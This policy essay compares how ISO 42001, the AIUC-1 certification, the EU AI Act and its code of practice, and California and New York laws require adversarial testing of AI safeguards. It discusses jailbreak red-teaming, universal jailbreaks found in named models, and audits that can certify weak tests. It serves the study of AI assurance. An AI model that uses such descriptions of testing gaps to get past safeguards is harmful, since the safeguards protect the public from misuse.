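No published AI rule requires as much evidence as a developer would have after building the whole case for the weapons filter. Nearly all the rules require documents, and many also require some proof that safeguards ran. Several require adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system, but none of them specifies how strong the attackers must be or how many of their attempts may succeed.

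### Certificates and audits

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows only that an organisation has a working process for managing its AI systems, much as its counterpart does for information security. One of the standard's 38 reference controls has the organisation define how it will verify and validate its systems. A company could meet that control by measuring how often its chatbot answers correctly. If the company plans to hire a red team because it considers jailbreaks a serious risk, the certifier can check that it followed the plan, but the standard doesn't require such a plan. The certifier returns about once a year, according to StartISO's *Maintaining Compliance*, so a developer that replaced its model as quickly as Anthropic replaced Fable 5 would release three or four models between visits.

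The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Its guidelines for checking these controls at companies that build models, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), go further than the ISO standard. The auditor should make sure that adversarial testing "takes place and that findings are properly mitigated", and should confirm that each model in a sample was tested this way before release. The auditor also compares the company's list of models with its training logs and deployment systems. This makes it harder to leave a model off the list, which is a common weakness of audit samples.

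However, the guidelines don't set a minimum level of effort for the attack. A developer whose engineers spent an afternoon attacking the weapons filter and one that hired a red team for two months could both produce the record the auditor wants. The guidelines call for an independent audit at least once a year, in which the auditor relies partly on attestations the company already has, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate.

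AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, such as a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for such agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the requirements then in force. Adversarial testing must take place "at least quarterly", and outside experts must also test for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions at least every three months. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

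These frequent tests mostly concern harm to the agent's users and the company that runs it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer. AIUC lists monitoring for such misuse as something a company may do, rather than something it should do. Leaving this testing to the developer is sensible, because an online shop that builds an agent on Claude can't test whether Claude helps people make nerve agents. But the shop's certificate then adds nothing to what Anthropic has already reported about that risk.

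AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this to the credit-rating agencies whose customers paid for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor seeking certification also chooses its auditor and which agent to have certified. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That incentive should work fairly well for mistaken refunds or leaked data, but it is much weaker for a mass-casualty attack because the losses could far exceed what any startup could pay. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence".

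The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies on its public registry can now display an AIUC-1 mark there. A buyer who sees the mark still has to find out which agent, model version and tools the audit covered.

### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers must also reduce the risks they find, but the article doesn't set a standard for how well a safeguard has to work or require an outsider to do the testing. The European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

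Most developers are expected to comply with the EU AI Act through a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks, but doesn't define "sufficiently". A developer has to set measurable risk levels, defined mainly by what the model can do. It could therefore state exactly when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a filter without stating how long the filter should withstand attack. It can also give its estimate of the remaining risk as a single word, such as "moderate".

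In other respects, the code comes close to requiring a safety case. Before launch, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report has to contain, among other things:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards or switching them off
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
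- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out
- the limitations of the safeguards
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples show a reader what a test looked like, but they are weak evidence of the grader's accuracy. A grader that judged all five correctly could still be wrong on up to 45% of the rest, according to the formula for clean audit samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a test found no jailbreaks.

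The code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer can go without external evaluators if it has already proven the model comparably safe, or if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that the second exception could matter a great deal. When external evaluators take part, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that they can run the positive control needed to support a clean result.

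After launch, the developer has to give outside evaluators free access, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It can't retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These requirements provide much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for, but only for evaluators the developer has accepted.

The public sees only summaries of the reports, so the code depends heavily on the AI Office having staff who can find weak points in a company's argument. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

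Separate duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. The Act also requires developers to set their measures and thresholds before testing, which would prevent them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But the company usually picks the threshold and assesses itself. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already require outside assessment.

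Nobody has yet settled how to measure this kind of resistance to attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines whether companies can put Article 15 into practice, and is intended to inform the standards and measurement methods that are supposed to support it. The delay gives the people writing those standards and methods more time, but it also lets an employer's screening tool stay on sale for another year without any of this evidence.

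### American rules

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company tests its safeguards and uses third parties to assess them. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far third parties were involved. A company that uses no third parties can comply by reporting that truthfully.

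The law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments, which gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. A company can almost never be shown to have broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards", unlike a promise to keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the fine is up to $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

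New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require outsiders to run attack tests either.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it accepts. Thirty days would be long enough to find a jailbreak like the one AISI found in GPT-5.5 in six hours, but it would leave much less margin for repairing the weakness and having a new team attack the repair.

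The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but in the same month the government put export controls on Fable 5 and lifted them only after CAISI had tested its safeguards. Anthropic therefore needed an outside body to run attack tests before it could sell the model, although no published rule required them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Documents | Proof of operation | Adversarial testing | Outside verification | How often |
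|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes, of the management process | Only if the organisation chooses it | Yes, by an accredited certifier | Every three years, with yearly surveillance |
| AI Controls Matrix guidelines | Yes | Yes, partly by sampling | Yes, but with no minimum effort | Yes, by an independent auditor | At least yearly |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the agent; weapons misuse rests on the model developer's results | Yes, by an auditor and AIUC | Yearly audit; tests at least quarterly |
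| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not required | No fixed interval |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Monitoring after launch | Yes; safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" | Yes, with two exceptions | Before launch and after major changes; framework review at least yearly |
| EU high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Logs and monitoring | Resistance to attack required; method left open | For some systems only | Before sale and after substantial changes |
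| California, SB 53 | Yes, published | The company must follow its framework, but nobody routinely checks | The company describes its own approach | The company describes its own approach | With each new model; framework review yearly |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, published | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days before release |

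A "yes" in the adversarial testing column can mean very different amounts of work. For example, AIUC-1 requires tests more often than the EU's code does, but the code's tests have to address weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

### What company frameworks promise

Laws increasingly refer to the companies' own frameworks, so the commitments in them matter. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI companies agreed to publish one. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks then available against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already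 use.

One criterion is proof that the measures against misuse are sufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon shared the highest score, 25%, which means that a framework covers the subject partially, with few details. The other six companies scored lower. Anthropic and Meta, for example, commit to stress-testing their safeguards, but Meta's commitment covers only models it isn't considering for release. None of the 12 companies shows in advance that its safeguards would meet its own threshold.

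Most frameworks contain no testable threshold. In one study, no company scored above 10% for setting measurable safeguard targets. The study's example of such a target is a jailbreak success rate below 1%, but even that would mean little without specifying the attacker's budget. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what its safeguards should achieve.

The frameworks offer little outside verification to make up for this. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored as high as 25% for having outsiders verify these safeguards, and both leave that verification to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

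Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors have weaker ones. Anthropic's framework allowed this if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If two companies reason this way, each can cite the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

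### What the scores leave out

The study graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good work it described elsewhere. For example, Anthropic got no credit for having already tested its classifiers with thousands of machine-written jailbreaks and two public contests, which is much better evidence than a promise to test. A company could also get credit for a commitment it didn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

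The grades measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn a high score for mentioning outside auditors and then hire weak ones. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

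FAR.AI's attack tests of July 2026 allow a rough check on the grades. For risk treatment, the part of the study that covers safeguards, Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. In FAR.AI's random search, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI also held up best and xAI's did worst. But with only four companies, a match this good would happen by chance one time in 12.

The criterion on proof did worse. Google DeepMind got 25%, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, although FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in Google DeepMind's model and none in the other two companies' models. A buyer who compared only the frameworks would not have seen this difference.

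### Should the law require outside testing?

The best argument for mandatory outside testing is that developers' own tests keep missing vulnerabilities, such as the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 before its launch. When testing is voluntary, a developer can also stop inviting a tester who finds too much. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

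Opponents worry about cost, which depends mostly on how many models a law covers. The chairs who drafted the EU's code assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If each model needs three specialists for four weeks, testing 40 models a year would take about 10 full-time people, which is feasible now. Testing 200 would take about 52, and there may not be that many people who can do it well. A law that covered every large model would probably produce many weak tests, so laws should start with the few models whose failure could do the most harm.

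A standard can also be set too early. If a law had required resistance to the best-known jailbreaks of 2024, developers could pass today by blocking prompts that few attackers still use. The EU's code avoids this by referring to the "state of the art", but that leaves companies and regulators to argue about what the phrase means. It makes more sense for a law to specify the parts of a test that don't go out of date, such as who chooses the testers and when the developer sets the pass mark, and to let the testers choose the attacks.

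The fear of box-ticking is well founded, given how quickly some vendors now promise SOC 2 reports. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models. A rule that requires only proof of testing would make this problem worse. The attestations banks receive under DORA already have this weakness because they omit the bank's results. Publishing the results, but not the method of attack, would give customers something to compare.

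Mandatory testing could also favour large companies, which can pay for it more easily and often help to write the standards. California's revenue threshold and the code's simpler rules for small firms deal with much of the cost problem, but they don't prevent large developers from shaping the tests to suit their own products. Large companies helped develop both Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale and the Frontier Model Forum's similar one. Independent testers and smaller companies should have real influence over such standards before any law adopts them.

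The code already requires each developer to explain how its safeguards are "sufficiently robust". The AI Office could improve on this without a new law by announcing that it will give little weight to an explanation unless the developer wrote down, before testing began, how many hours a skilled attacker should need and how many harmful answers would count as a failure.
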